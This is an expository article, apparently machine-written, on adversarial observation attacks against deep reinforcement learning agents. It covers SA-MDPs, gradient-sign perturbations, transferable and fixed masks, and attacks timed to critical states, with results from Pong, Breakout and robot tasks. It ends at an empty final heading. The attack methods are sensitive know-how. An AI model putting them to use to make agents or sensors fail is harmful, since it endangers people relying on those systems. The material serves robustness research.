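# Adversarial observation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, analysed as Markov decision processes

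## What is an adversarial observation attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

An adversarial observation attack deliberately changes the input of a trained agent to make it act badly. The attacker alters only the picture, sensor reading or position report that the agent receives, not its surroundings. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, for instance in a video game or in driving a car. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. A tiny, well-chosen change in a neural network's input can completely change its output, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues found in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that trained agents share this weakness.

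### Adversarial examples for image classifiers

Researchers first studied the weakness in image classifiers. A classifier is a function f that takes an image x, written as a list of pixel values, and returns a label such as "panda". An adversarial example is an image that looks the same as x to a person but receives a different label. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who also gave a formal definition. Scale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, pick a wrong label l, and look for the perturbation r that solves

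minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here m is the number of pixel values, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The condition on x + r only ensures that the result is a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem approximately for AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time. They altered a set of correctly classified pictures so that AlexNet labelled them as ostriches, with an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 examples.

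Most later work instead fixes a limit ε on the size of the perturbation and seeks to do as much harm as possible within it. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues applied to agents, does this with only a single gradient step. The form of the attack depends on the norm used to measure size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no pixel may change by more than ε, so the attacker spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. An ℓ₁ limit caps the total change across all pixels, so the attacker can concentrate it on a handful of them.

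Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial change of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits (a standard deviation of 1) that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, and ordinary sensor noise is not chosen to point in a harmful direction.

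### Markov decision processes, with Pong as the example

A reinforcement learning agent has to act again in the new situation that follows each action, whereas a classifier is finished once it gives a label. The standard model for such repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a set S of states, a set A of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

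The Atari game Pong is a common test case. According to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* documentation, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. The reward is +1 when the ball passes the opponent's paddle, −1 when it passes the agent's, and 0 on all other steps, which are the great majority. The interface offers six actions, but up, down and stay are enough here. The state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and both paddles, and the score.

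A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for acting: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately. Grand-Clément mentions another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the process stops and gives no further reward.

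The value V(s) of a state is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. When the ball is in mid-court every action earns 0 immediately, yet Q(s, up) and Q(s, down) may differ a good deal, because one of them leads to a lost point twenty steps later. For the best possible policy the action-values, written Q*, satisfy the Bellman equation

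Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the next action a′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next.

Work on attacks very often uses two training algorithms. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q* with a neural network and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the action probabilities directly and removes the incentive to change them much in any single update.

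### States and observations

The state is whatever determines what happens next. The observation is what the agent receives, which can differ from the state. The DQN of Mnih and colleagues, for example, received only the Atari screen, not the emulator's internal state. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so different states can produce the same image. Mnih and colleagues therefore gave the network the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, so that it could recover the motion. Much of the literature treats this stack of frames as if it were the state.

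A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) separates the true state from what the agent observes. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and, for each state, a fixed probability distribution from which the observation is drawn. An agent in a POMDP can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and update it after every action and observation (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

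Ordinary sensor noise fits this model well. If a car's satellite positioning receiver is usually a few metres off, its observation distribution is spread around the car's true position. A wall on the left doesn't make the receiver more likely to err in the direction that sends the car into the wall.

### One attacked time step

An attacker does choose the error with the wall in mind. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to model this. An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a perturbation set B(s) for each state s, containing the false observations that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s. The adversary is a function ν that picks one element ν(s) of B(s). If the ball in Pong is heading for the top of the agent's side,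 one step runs as follows.

1. The game is in the true state s, and the paddle ought to go up.
2. The adversary, who knows s, shows the agent a false observation ν(s) from B(s), in which the ball is lower than it really is.
3. The agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), the rule it would follow if the picture were true, and moves down.
4. The game computes the reward and the next state from s and the action "down". The real ball flies on towards the top, and the paddle is now further from it.

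Huang and colleagues attacked a DQN playing Pong, using perturbations with a limited ℓ₁ norm. The best perturbation their method found added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point.

The false observation affects step 4 only through the agent's action, because the attacker doesn't alter the reward or the environment's dynamics. This also limits the damage in any single step. At worst, the attacker gets the agent to take the most harmful action that its policy would take on some observation in B(s).

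The set B(s) limits what the adversary can show the agent when the true state is s. Zhang and colleagues point out that without such a limit the problem could become trivial. They intend B(s) to contain "neighbouring" states, such as all positions within a sensor's error range. For an agent that plays from the screen, B(s) is typically the set of images in which no pixel differs from the true one by more than ε. They also note that the adversary need not be a person, since it can represent the worst case of measurement error. In their example, a car plans its route from a reported position and drives into a wall because the report is slightly wrong.

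If the adversary's rule ν were fixed in advance, the problem would be a POMDP, because the agent would face a fixed relation between states and observations and could learn to allow for it. But the worst-case adversary picks ν to suit the agent's policy, so a new policy brings new errors. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) gives this dependence of observations on the adversary's policy as the reason why a standard POMDP cannot express the problem. The dependence also removes a guarantee that holds for ordinary MDPs. A finite MDP with discounting always has a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state and is optimal from every starting point, but Zhang and colleagues proved that an SA-MDP may have no such policy, even if randomisation is allowed.

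Zhang and colleagues assume an adversary that looks only at the current state and follows a fixed rule. Kaplowitz and colleagues let both the agent and the adversary remember the past, which makes the problem considerably larger.

### Where else an attacker can intervene

The observation is one of four points at which an attacker can tamper with an agent. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) identifies these points as the moments in each time step when information passes between agent and environment. The table lists them in order, with an example from Pong.

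| Attack | What the attacker replaces | What this affects directly | In Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The true state, before the agent observes it | Observation, reward and next state | Moving the ball in the game's memory |
| Observation | What the agent receives as input | The agent's action | Painting a false ball on the screen image |
| Action | The action on its way to the environment | Reward and next state | Turning "up" into "down" after the agent has chosen |
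| Reward | The reward on its way to the agent | The reward that the agent receives | Reporting a lost point as a won one |

At each moment, only some manipulations are feasible, because others are physically impossible or would raise suspicion. McMahan and colleagues let the feasible set depend on everything that has already happened in the step, so the set of feasible false observations, B(s, o), varies with the true state s and the true observation o. An attacker may also combine several of the four types of manipulation.

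Within one step, an unrestricted action attack is at least as strong as any observation attack, because it can impose the worst action directly, while an observation attack has to induce the agent to choose it. A reward attack does its harm during training. Once the agent has stopped learning, it chooses its actions from observations alone, so false rewards don't change its behaviour.

Terminology varies. Many authors use "state perturbations" to mean false observations of an unchanged state. McMahan and colleagues use "state attack" only for a change to the world itself, and call false reports of a fully observable state "perceived-state attacks". Wu and colleagues list five targets of attack: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies.

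### Robust MDPs and adversarial opponents

Observation attacks are easy to confuse with robust MDPs because both involve a policy's performance in the worst case. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state but knows only that the transition probabilities belong to an uncertainty set, for example because they were estimated from limited data. It looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst member of that set. Zhang and colleagues regard this as the right model for changes in physical parameters such as mass or length. In Pong, it would cover a ball that bounces faster than it did in training but is shown accurately on the screen.

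An example from Grand-Clément shows the value of true observations. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and both states lead back to the start. An adversary chooses which action leads to the good state, and that choice never changes. The best policy without memory picks either action with equal probability on every visit to the start, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that picks at random only on the first visit, then keeps to that action if it led to the good state and otherwise keeps to the other one, guarantees about 4.29. If an attacker makes the good and bad states look alike, an agent that relies on its observations learns nothing from its first visit and loses this advantage.

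Adversarial opponents are more closely related to observation attacks. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) object that an attacker usually cannot edit another agent's input. For example, a pedestrian can walk in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to chosen pixels of its camera image. They therefore trained opponents that act in the same world as the victim, a simulated humanoid robot. In one game, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. An ordinary trained blocker stopped it in 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker, which had less than 3% of the victim's training time, won 86% of episodes without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions.

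Gleave and colleagues then tested whether the adversarial blocker was simply getting in the way. They blindfolded the victim by replacing the opponent's real position in its observations with a fixed, typical value. The blindfolded victim beat the same adversary 99% of the time, but did worse than before against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games. The harm had therefore come through the victim's observations, as in an observation attack. But those observations were accurate, because the blocker really was lying there, and the attacker was limited by the physics of its own body, not by a perturbation set B(s).

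### What the attacker knows, and when it acts

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the network's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, though it may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

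Papers on agents use the labels loosely. Huang and colleagues call an attacker "black-box" even when it knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacks only the random initial weights. NIST would call that grey-box. Such an attacker trains its own policy, computes perturbations against it and applies them to the target's observations, hoping that they transfer. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries unlimited samples of the victim's actions but no access to its weights. An attacker's knowledge of the environment is separate from its knowledge of the agent. The adversary in an SA-MDP knows the true state s, which someone who has only tapped a camera feed may not know.

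Attacks also differ in timing. Test-time attacks, which NIST calls evasion, target an agent that has finished training. They assume a fixed policy, which Gleave and colleagues argue is realistic because it is standard practice in safety-critical work to validate a model and then freeze it. Training-time attacks, or poisoning, corrupt what the agent learns. Behzadan and Munir mounted an early one against a DQN that was learning to play Pong, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017). A backdoor attack, the subject of *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), involves both stages. The attacker tampers with training so that a particular pattern in the input will later trigger bad behaviour. When triggered, it looks like an observation attack, but it exploits a weakness the attacker built in, whereas a test-time attacker has to find one left by ordinary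 training.

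## Do attacks made for image classifiers work on agents?

Attacks made for image classifiers also work on agents, with one adaptation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the correct label for each image, but frames of Pong aren't labelled with the correct move, so Huang and colleagues had to adapt the method.

### The fast gradient sign method

The method is easiest to derive for a linear function of the pixels, g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w₁η₁ + … + w_d η_d. If no pixel may change by more than ε, each term is largest when ηᵢ equals ε where wᵢ is positive and −ε where wᵢ is negative. The best perturbation is therefore

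η = ε sign(w)

and it raises the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Each pixel adds only a little, but all the additions point the same way. The agents of Huang and colleagues received four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so d was 28,224. If the weights are all about equally large, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel out and typically move the output only 1/168 as far (168 is the square root of 28,224). This is why random noise of the same size does so much less.

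A neural network is not linear, so FGSM uses a linear approximation around the current input. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ on image x with label y, a number that grows as the network gives y less probability. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel, and it takes the place of w:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Computing this gradient takes a single backward pass through the network. The approximation is crude, but Huang and colleagues say it still fools many classifiers because deep networks often learn functions made up of surprisingly large linear pieces.

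### A substitute for the label

Huang and colleagues used the agent's most probable action, a*, as the label y, assuming that the agent plays well. The loss is then −log π(a* | x), so the attack lowers the probability of a*, but it doesn't control which action replaces it.

This works directly for a policy that outputs probabilities. A DQN, however, simply takes the action with the highest value. A very small change to the pixels normally leaves that choice exactly as it was, so the gradient is zero for almost every input and the formula gives no perturbation. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the action-values into probabilities with a softmax:

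π(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. They did this only to compute the perturbation. The agent under attack went on taking its highest-valued action.

### Three limits on size

The sign formula is best only under an ℓ∞ limit. Huang and colleagues also derived the best perturbation for two other norms, setting each budget to the size, in that norm, of a change of ε in every pixel.

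| Limit | Best perturbation for the linearised loss | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: no pixel changes by more than ε | ε sign(∇ₓJ) | A faint pattern over the whole image |
| ℓ₂: ‖η‖₂ at most ε√d | ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂ | A pattern that is stronger where the gradient is larger |
| ℓ₁: total change at most εd | Change the pixels with the largest gradients as far as they will go, until the budget runs out | A few pixels altered completely |

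With ε = 0.001, the ℓ₁ budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the 28,224 input values from black to white. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so an attacker can draw a false ball within this budget, as in the attack described earlier.

The ℓ∞ perturbation at ε = 0.001 is too small to store in an ordinary image file. Such files store brightness in 256 levels, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding to the nearest level removes the change. An agent that received the unrounded numbers still missed the ball. The result is striking, but its practical relevance is limited because the attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, not the picture on the screen.

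### The 2017 experiments

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained each agent with one of three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) or asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, limits how far each update can move the policy. In A3C, many copies of the agent learn in parallel, and a second output of the network estimates the value of each state. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Each reported return is an average over ten episodes.

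Every combination was vulnerable. In many cases the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. For the same ε, the ℓ₁ attack usually did the most damage. DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially to the ℓ∞ attack in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. All three algorithms used the same network architecture, so that can't explain the difference.

### Why perturbations transfer between agents

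These results assume that the attacker has the victim's weights. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that an image that fools one classifier often fools another, but there was good reason to doubt that this would hold for agents. A classifier learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas an agent gathers its own by playing, so its random starting weights and training algorithm affect which situations it meets. Two agents that play Pong well could have learned from quite different screens and rely on different features.

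Huang and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on one policy also harm another. Perturbations from a policy trained with the same algorithm as the victim did less harm than those computed on the victim itself, and those from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. Even these lowered the return significantly in most games, especially at larger ε. Under the ℓ₁ limit, switching algorithms weakened the attack very little in most cases. The test somewhat favoured the attacker, because both policies always had the same architecture and had learned the same game.

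Attacks can even transfer between episodes and games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2021) computed a direction of change from a single state and added it to every state of a different episode. Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0 is the normal score and 1 is the score from taking the worst action every time. Random noise of the same size caused damage below 0.1. The fixed direction caused damage of 1.00 in Pong, 0.98 in CrazyClimber and 0.96 in RoadRunner, and directions computed from a different game caused 0.95, 0.99 and 0.82 in the same three games. The damage also depends a good deal on how the direction is computed. In BankHeist, the first method caused damage of 0.76 and a second method only 0.12.

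Korkmaz attributes this to "non-robust features" in the training environments, patterns that help an agent choose well but that a tiny change can destroy. If these features belong to the games and not to any one agent, agents will learn them even when trained on separate experience. The directions even worked against agents trained to resist attack, and Korkmaz reports consistent results for several variants of the DQN architecture. The cross-game results are hard to explain if each agent has only its own weaknesses, though they don't identify the features.

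### One perturbation for every frame

If one direction works in many states, an attacker can compute it once and reuse it. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) gives practical reasons for wanting such a reusable attack. FGSM needs a new gradient at every step. Huang and colleagues' version also perturbs all four stacked frames, three of which are already in the agent's memory, so the attacker has to rewrite that memory. Depending on the implementation, each frame may then receive several perturbations, which together can exceed ε.

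Hussenot and colleagues attacked Rainbow, an improved DQN, by adding the same mask to every new frame. They made the mask from gradients summed over all the frames of a recorded episode. In Space Invaders, an ℓ₂ mask with an average size of one grey level out of 255 reduced the agent to random play. Perturbations computed separately for each frame did the same at only a fifth of that size. An ℓ∞ mask had little effect.

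Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, did get ℓ∞ masks to work. They recorded one episode and kept the states where the choice of action mattered most. They then went through these states repeatedly. Whenever the current mask failed to change the agent's action, they added the smallest change that did, then trimmed the mask so that no pixel changed by more than ε. They aimed for a mask that changed the action in 95% of the recorded states. Hussenot and colleagues' ℓ∞ version may have failed because they computed gradients for only the newest frame and ignored the mask on the older ones.

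At ε = 0.01, both FGSM and the fixed mask took a DQN in Pong from winning 21–0 to losing 0–21. In Freeway, the agent's score fell from 34 to 0 under FGSM and to 2.1 under the mask. Across three games and three algorithms, FGSM was generally the strongest attack, the mask was nearly as strong, and random noise had little effect.

Tekgul and colleagues also timed the attacks. Against the DQN in Pong, the attacker had about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds. Adding a mask took 0.027 milliseconds, after about 36 seconds to prepare it. So FGSM is fast enough for Atari, and the objection about speed applies mainly to slower, iterative attacks. The objection about memory still stands, because the attacker can add a mask to each frame as it arrives.

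Fixed perturbations also work on robots that learn by imitation. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of policy that copy human demonstrations of tasks such as lifting a cube. The demonstrator's action serves as the label, so the classifier method works without the substitute label that Huang and colleagues needed. A fixed perturbation of the camera image, computed with access to the policy's weights, cut average task success by at least 65% for every task and algorithm. Perturbations made for one algorithm and used on another cut success by up to 88% on the easiest task and 100% on the hardest.

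### Agents with memory

The simple attacks work much less well against some newer agents. DreamerV3 learns a model of its world and carries a memory, called a recurrent latent state, from one frame to the next. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked it with ε = 24/255 (about 0.094), nearly ten times the limit at which the DQN of Tekgul and colleagues lost every point. *CIVA* compared a fixed mask with a frame-by-frame attack that pushes the action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values.

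| Task | No attack | Frame-by-frame attack | Fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a simulated figure walk | 952 | 935 | 731 |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of frame-by-frame attacks to the agent's memory. They say that each perturbation differs from the last, so the latent state smooths out the changes before they can build up. That fits the walking task, where the constant mask did far better, but not Pong, where the frame-by-frame attacks did better.

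These figures probably understate the danger somewhat. The attack began only at step 200 of 1,000, each number averages only five episodes, and both attacks were baselines against which a new attack was meant to look good. The new attack, which lowers the agent's estimate of its future return, reduced the Pong score to 3. An agent with memory is therefore harder to attack with methods made for image classifiers, but it is still vulnerable to other attacks.

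### What the borrowed method takes for granted

FGSM pushes an agent away from its preferred action, which does harm only if that action was good. Hussenot and colleagues showed that attacks can also help an agent. They made one mask for each action and let a Rainbow agent, the better player, choose which mask to add to a DQN's input. The DQN took Rainbow's action more than 95% of the time and reached Rainbow's score. The masks were visible but covered little of the screen. *CopyCAT* (2019), the revised version of the paper, put a hard limit on how much any pixel could change. With a new perturbation for each frame, the attack could make even a network with random weights play Space Invaders as well as Rainbow.

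FGSM also perturbs every frame by the same ε. That makes sense for a classifier, where each image is scored separately. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is flying away often has no effect on the score, because the paddle has time to come back, so an attacker who picks the right moments can leave most frames unchanged.

Even when the preferred action is the best one, replacing it may do little harm. In the game JamesBond, Korkmaz's fixed direction caused damage of 0.61 on the damage scale, compared with 0.10 for a new perturbation in each state. The new perturbations led to a different action in every state, while the fixed direction kept pushing the agent towards the same action and stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

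Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small maze in which the routes to the best and worst outcomes pass through the same square and leave it by the same step. An attack that always pushes the agent off its preferred action discourages that step, so it steers the agent away from both outcomes. They also measured how much this weakens the attack on real games. The table shows a DQN's average scores over five episodes under the attack of Huang and colleagues, with one gradient step (FGSM) and with ten smaller ones. In the last column, the attacker first trained a policy to score as badly as possible, then steered the DQN towards that policy's actions, also with ten gradient steps.

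| Game | No attack | Random noise | One step | Ten steps | Steering towards a losing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 7,380 | 275 | 210 | 14 |
| Pong | 20.5 | 19.9 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Space Invaders | 509 | 217 | 80 | 172 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 976 | 189 | 211 | 7 |

The agent scored higher under ten steps than under one in Space Invaders and BeamRider, even though ten steps should lower the probability of the preferred action more. An agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, also scored higher under ten steps in those two games and in Qbert. With only five episodes per figure, the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The gap between the last two columns is much less likely to be, since both attacks had the same size limit and number of steps, and differed only in the actions they aimed for.

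## Why does a wrong action differ from a wrong label?

A wrong action changes the state from which the agent chooses next, whereas a wrong label affects only the image that received it. One wrong action may therefore lead to many others, or do no harm if the agent has time to correct it. This makes the share of steps on which an attack changes the agent's action a poor guide to how much return the agent loses.

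### How one false observation changes an episode

Suppose the attacker in the earlier Pong example shows the agent a single false frame, at step t. The agent moves down instead of up, and the paddle ends up too low. At step t + 1 the agent sees a true frame, but of a state that would not have arisen without the attack, so it may again choose a different action. That action helps determine the state at step t + 2, and so on to the end of the episode.

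With hats marking the attacked episode, each step follows the rule

â_t ~ π(· | ν(ŝ_t)), ŝ_{t+1} ~ p(· | ŝ_t, â_t)

In a Markov decision process, the transition probabilities p depend on the agent's action, so one wrong action can affect every later state. A classifier's label does not affect its next input, so image 51 is the same whatever label image 50 received.

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) describes two further differences. The attacker can choose whether to attack at each step, so an episode of L steps allows 2^L schedules, or more than 10^30 for 100 steps. The success of an attack on an agent is also measured by how much it reduces the agent's reward, whereas any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier.

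The loop could also make the attack harder, since the agent drifts into situations that the attacker did not prepare for. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested this on robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They designed an adversarial patch, a small square with a misleading pattern, from only the first 40 frames of tasks that could last 520 steps, and kept it in view for the rest of the episode. Unfamiliar situations gave the robot little protection, at least against this attack, which succeeded in 89.1% of episodes on the longest tasks, compared with 47% to 59% for three earlier patch designs under the same restriction.

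### A 1% error rate beside a cliff

Take an attack that causes a wrong output 1% of the time, independently at each step. A classifier that was otherwise always right falls to 99% accuracy. Now let an agent walk along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong move is fatal. It needs 100 correct moves in a row, and its chance of surviving is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

In an open field, a wrong move only takes the agent one step back. Its average progress is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 steps per move, so it covers 100 steps in about 102 moves. The same 1% error rate lowers the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point, kills the cliff walker in 63% of attempts and delays the field walker by about two moves.

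It also matters who picks the moment. The table compares random errors with a single error that an attacker can place anywhere.

| Task | Each output has a 1% chance of being wrong | Exactly one wrong output, placed by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 100 images | 1 wrong label on average | 1 wrong label |
| Walking 100 steps in an open field | About 2 extra moves | 2 extra moves |
| Walking 100 steps, 5 of them beside a cliff | Falls in 5% of walks | Falls every time |
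| Walking 100 steps, all beside a cliff | Falls in 63% of walks | Falls every time |

The third row is probably the most typical of real tasks. Random errors rarely fall on one of the five dangerous steps, so the walker looks safe when tested with them, but an attacker can kill it by causing a single wrong move at one of those steps.

These figures assume that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. Often it does, because an agent trained mainly on good trajectories has little experience of the states that mistakes lead to. If every move after the first wrong one is also wrong, the agent makes about 37 wrong moves on average in 100 steps instead of one, and about 114 in 200 steps instead of two. Imitation learning researchers have long studied this compounding of errors.

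### What a single wrong action costs

The value functions of an MDP give the cost of a mistake exactly. If the agent takes action a once in state s and then plays normally, it loses V(s) − Q(s, a) in expected return. For a whole attack, the losses add up:

natural return − attacked return = E[Σ γᵗ (V(s_t) − Q(s_t, a_t))]

Here V and Q are the value functions of the agent without an attack, while the states s_t and actions a_t come from the attacked episode. This identity, the performance difference lemma, holds because Q(s_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV(s_{t+1}). After this substitution, each later V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave V(s₀), the natural return, minus the rewards that the attacked agent collects.

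The cliff example provides a check. If the agent earns an undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the end, a step over the edge loses 1 and a correct step loses 0. The agent has not yet fallen at step t with probability 0.99^(t−1) and errs there with probability 0.01, so the expected loss at that step is 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1). Over 100 steps these losses add up to 0.63, which is the probability of falling.

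An attacker can do more damage by causing mistakes when they lose the agent a lot of reward, and by steering the agent into states where later mistakes will. In Pong, the most damaging mistakes are those made when the ball is close to the paddle. For this reason, *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) lets the attacker divide a single perturbation budget unevenly over an episode.

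### Attacks that choose their moment

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether an attacker gains by waiting for the right frames. They used FGSM at ε = 0.001 to attack an A3C agent playing Pong and compared three attack schedules.

| Schedule | Perturbed frames per episode | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A perturbation in every tenth frame, the others left clean | About 125 | Weak |
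| A new perturbation every tenth frame, reused in the frames between | All | As strong as a new perturbation for every frame |
| A perturbation only when the agent's value estimate is above 1.4 | About 120 | Very strong |

The first and last schedules perturb almost the same number of frames, so the difference must come from the timing. Nine clean frames out of ten presumably give the agent time to bring the paddle back, as in the open field. Kos and Song chose to perturb frames with a high value estimate because the agent is then close to winning a reward.

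A high value doesn't always mean that the next action matters, however. An agent can be about to win a point whatever it does. Lin and colleagues looked instead at how strongly the agent prefers one action over another:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

where the maximum and minimum run over the actions. Their attacker strikes only when c(s) reaches a threshold β, and a higher threshold means fewer strikes. For a DQN they used a softmax, as Huang and colleagues had. They also chose the replacement action, computing each perturbation so as to make the agent take the action it liked least. In their Pong example, c is low at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation there has no effect on the score. At step 84 the ball is about to arrive and c is high. A perturbation turns "up" into "down", and the agent misses.

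Lin and colleagues tested DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games, changing no pixel by more than about 0.007. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them.

A recent comparison is less favourable to timed attacks. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran both methods, along with FGSM applied to every frame. The table gives the agents' average scores over ten runs in which the attacker knew the agent's weights.

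| Game and agent | No attack | Every frame | High-value frames (Kos and Song) | Strong-preference frames (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 19.8 | −20.3 | −18.4 | −17.9 |
| Pong, A3C | 21.0 | −20.4 | −19.4 | −10.8 |
| Breakout, DQN | 356 | 34 | 31 | 58 |
| Breakout, A3C | 385 | 35 | 32 | 55 |

Timed attacks still did most of the damage that constant attacks did, but usually not all of it. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding the critical states. The order changed when the attacker had to compute perturbations on a substitute agent. The DQN playing Breakout then scored 118 under constant FGSM, 88 under the value-based attack and 68 under the preference-based one. In Pong, all three attacks failed almost completely in that setting, and the DQN still scored about 18 points.

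The strength of the agent's preference for its action, which c measures in the identity above, is also an imperfect sign of how much harm a mistake would do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The driving agent had its strongest preferences on straight stretches, where it collected the most reward. A wrong turn of the wheel did little harm there, whereas near a corner the car was unstable and easy to crash.

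Sun and colleagues therefore predicted the damage directly. At each step, their attacker uses a learned model of the environment to predict the result of every possible short sequence of wrong actions a few steps ahead, and compares it with what would happen without an attack. In TORCS, they measured danger by the car's distance from the middle of the road. The attacker acts only if some sequence would increase the danger by more than a set threshold. The table shows how many steps each method had to attack for a similar effect.

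| Task | Timing by preference | Timing by predicted damage |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 steps (9.0% of steps) | 2 steps |
| Breakout | 5 steps (4.5% of steps) | 2 steps |
| TORCS | 80 steps (20% of steps) | 1 step |

To time their attacks better, Sun and colleagues trained predictive models on about 20 million frames and had to write a measure of danger for each task. They also trained an adversary that needs no such measure. With that adversary, one wrong action sharply reduced the reward of a simulated one-legged hopping robot, while it took five to do the same to a running robot called HalfCheetah. Tasks evidently differ a good deal in how many mistakes an agent can make before its reward falls sharply.

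The two steps needed in Pong show why an attacker can't just wait for the single most damaging mistake. After one wrong move the paddle can still reach the ball, so V(s) − Q(s, a) is close to zero. But that move leads to a state where another wrong move loses the point. An attacker who looks only at the current step would therefore never make the agent take the first wrong move. Qiaoben and colleagues make a related point with a second maze, where an attacker who can choose which steps to attack may still miss the worst outcome because they choose without knowing where it lies.

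### After the attack stops

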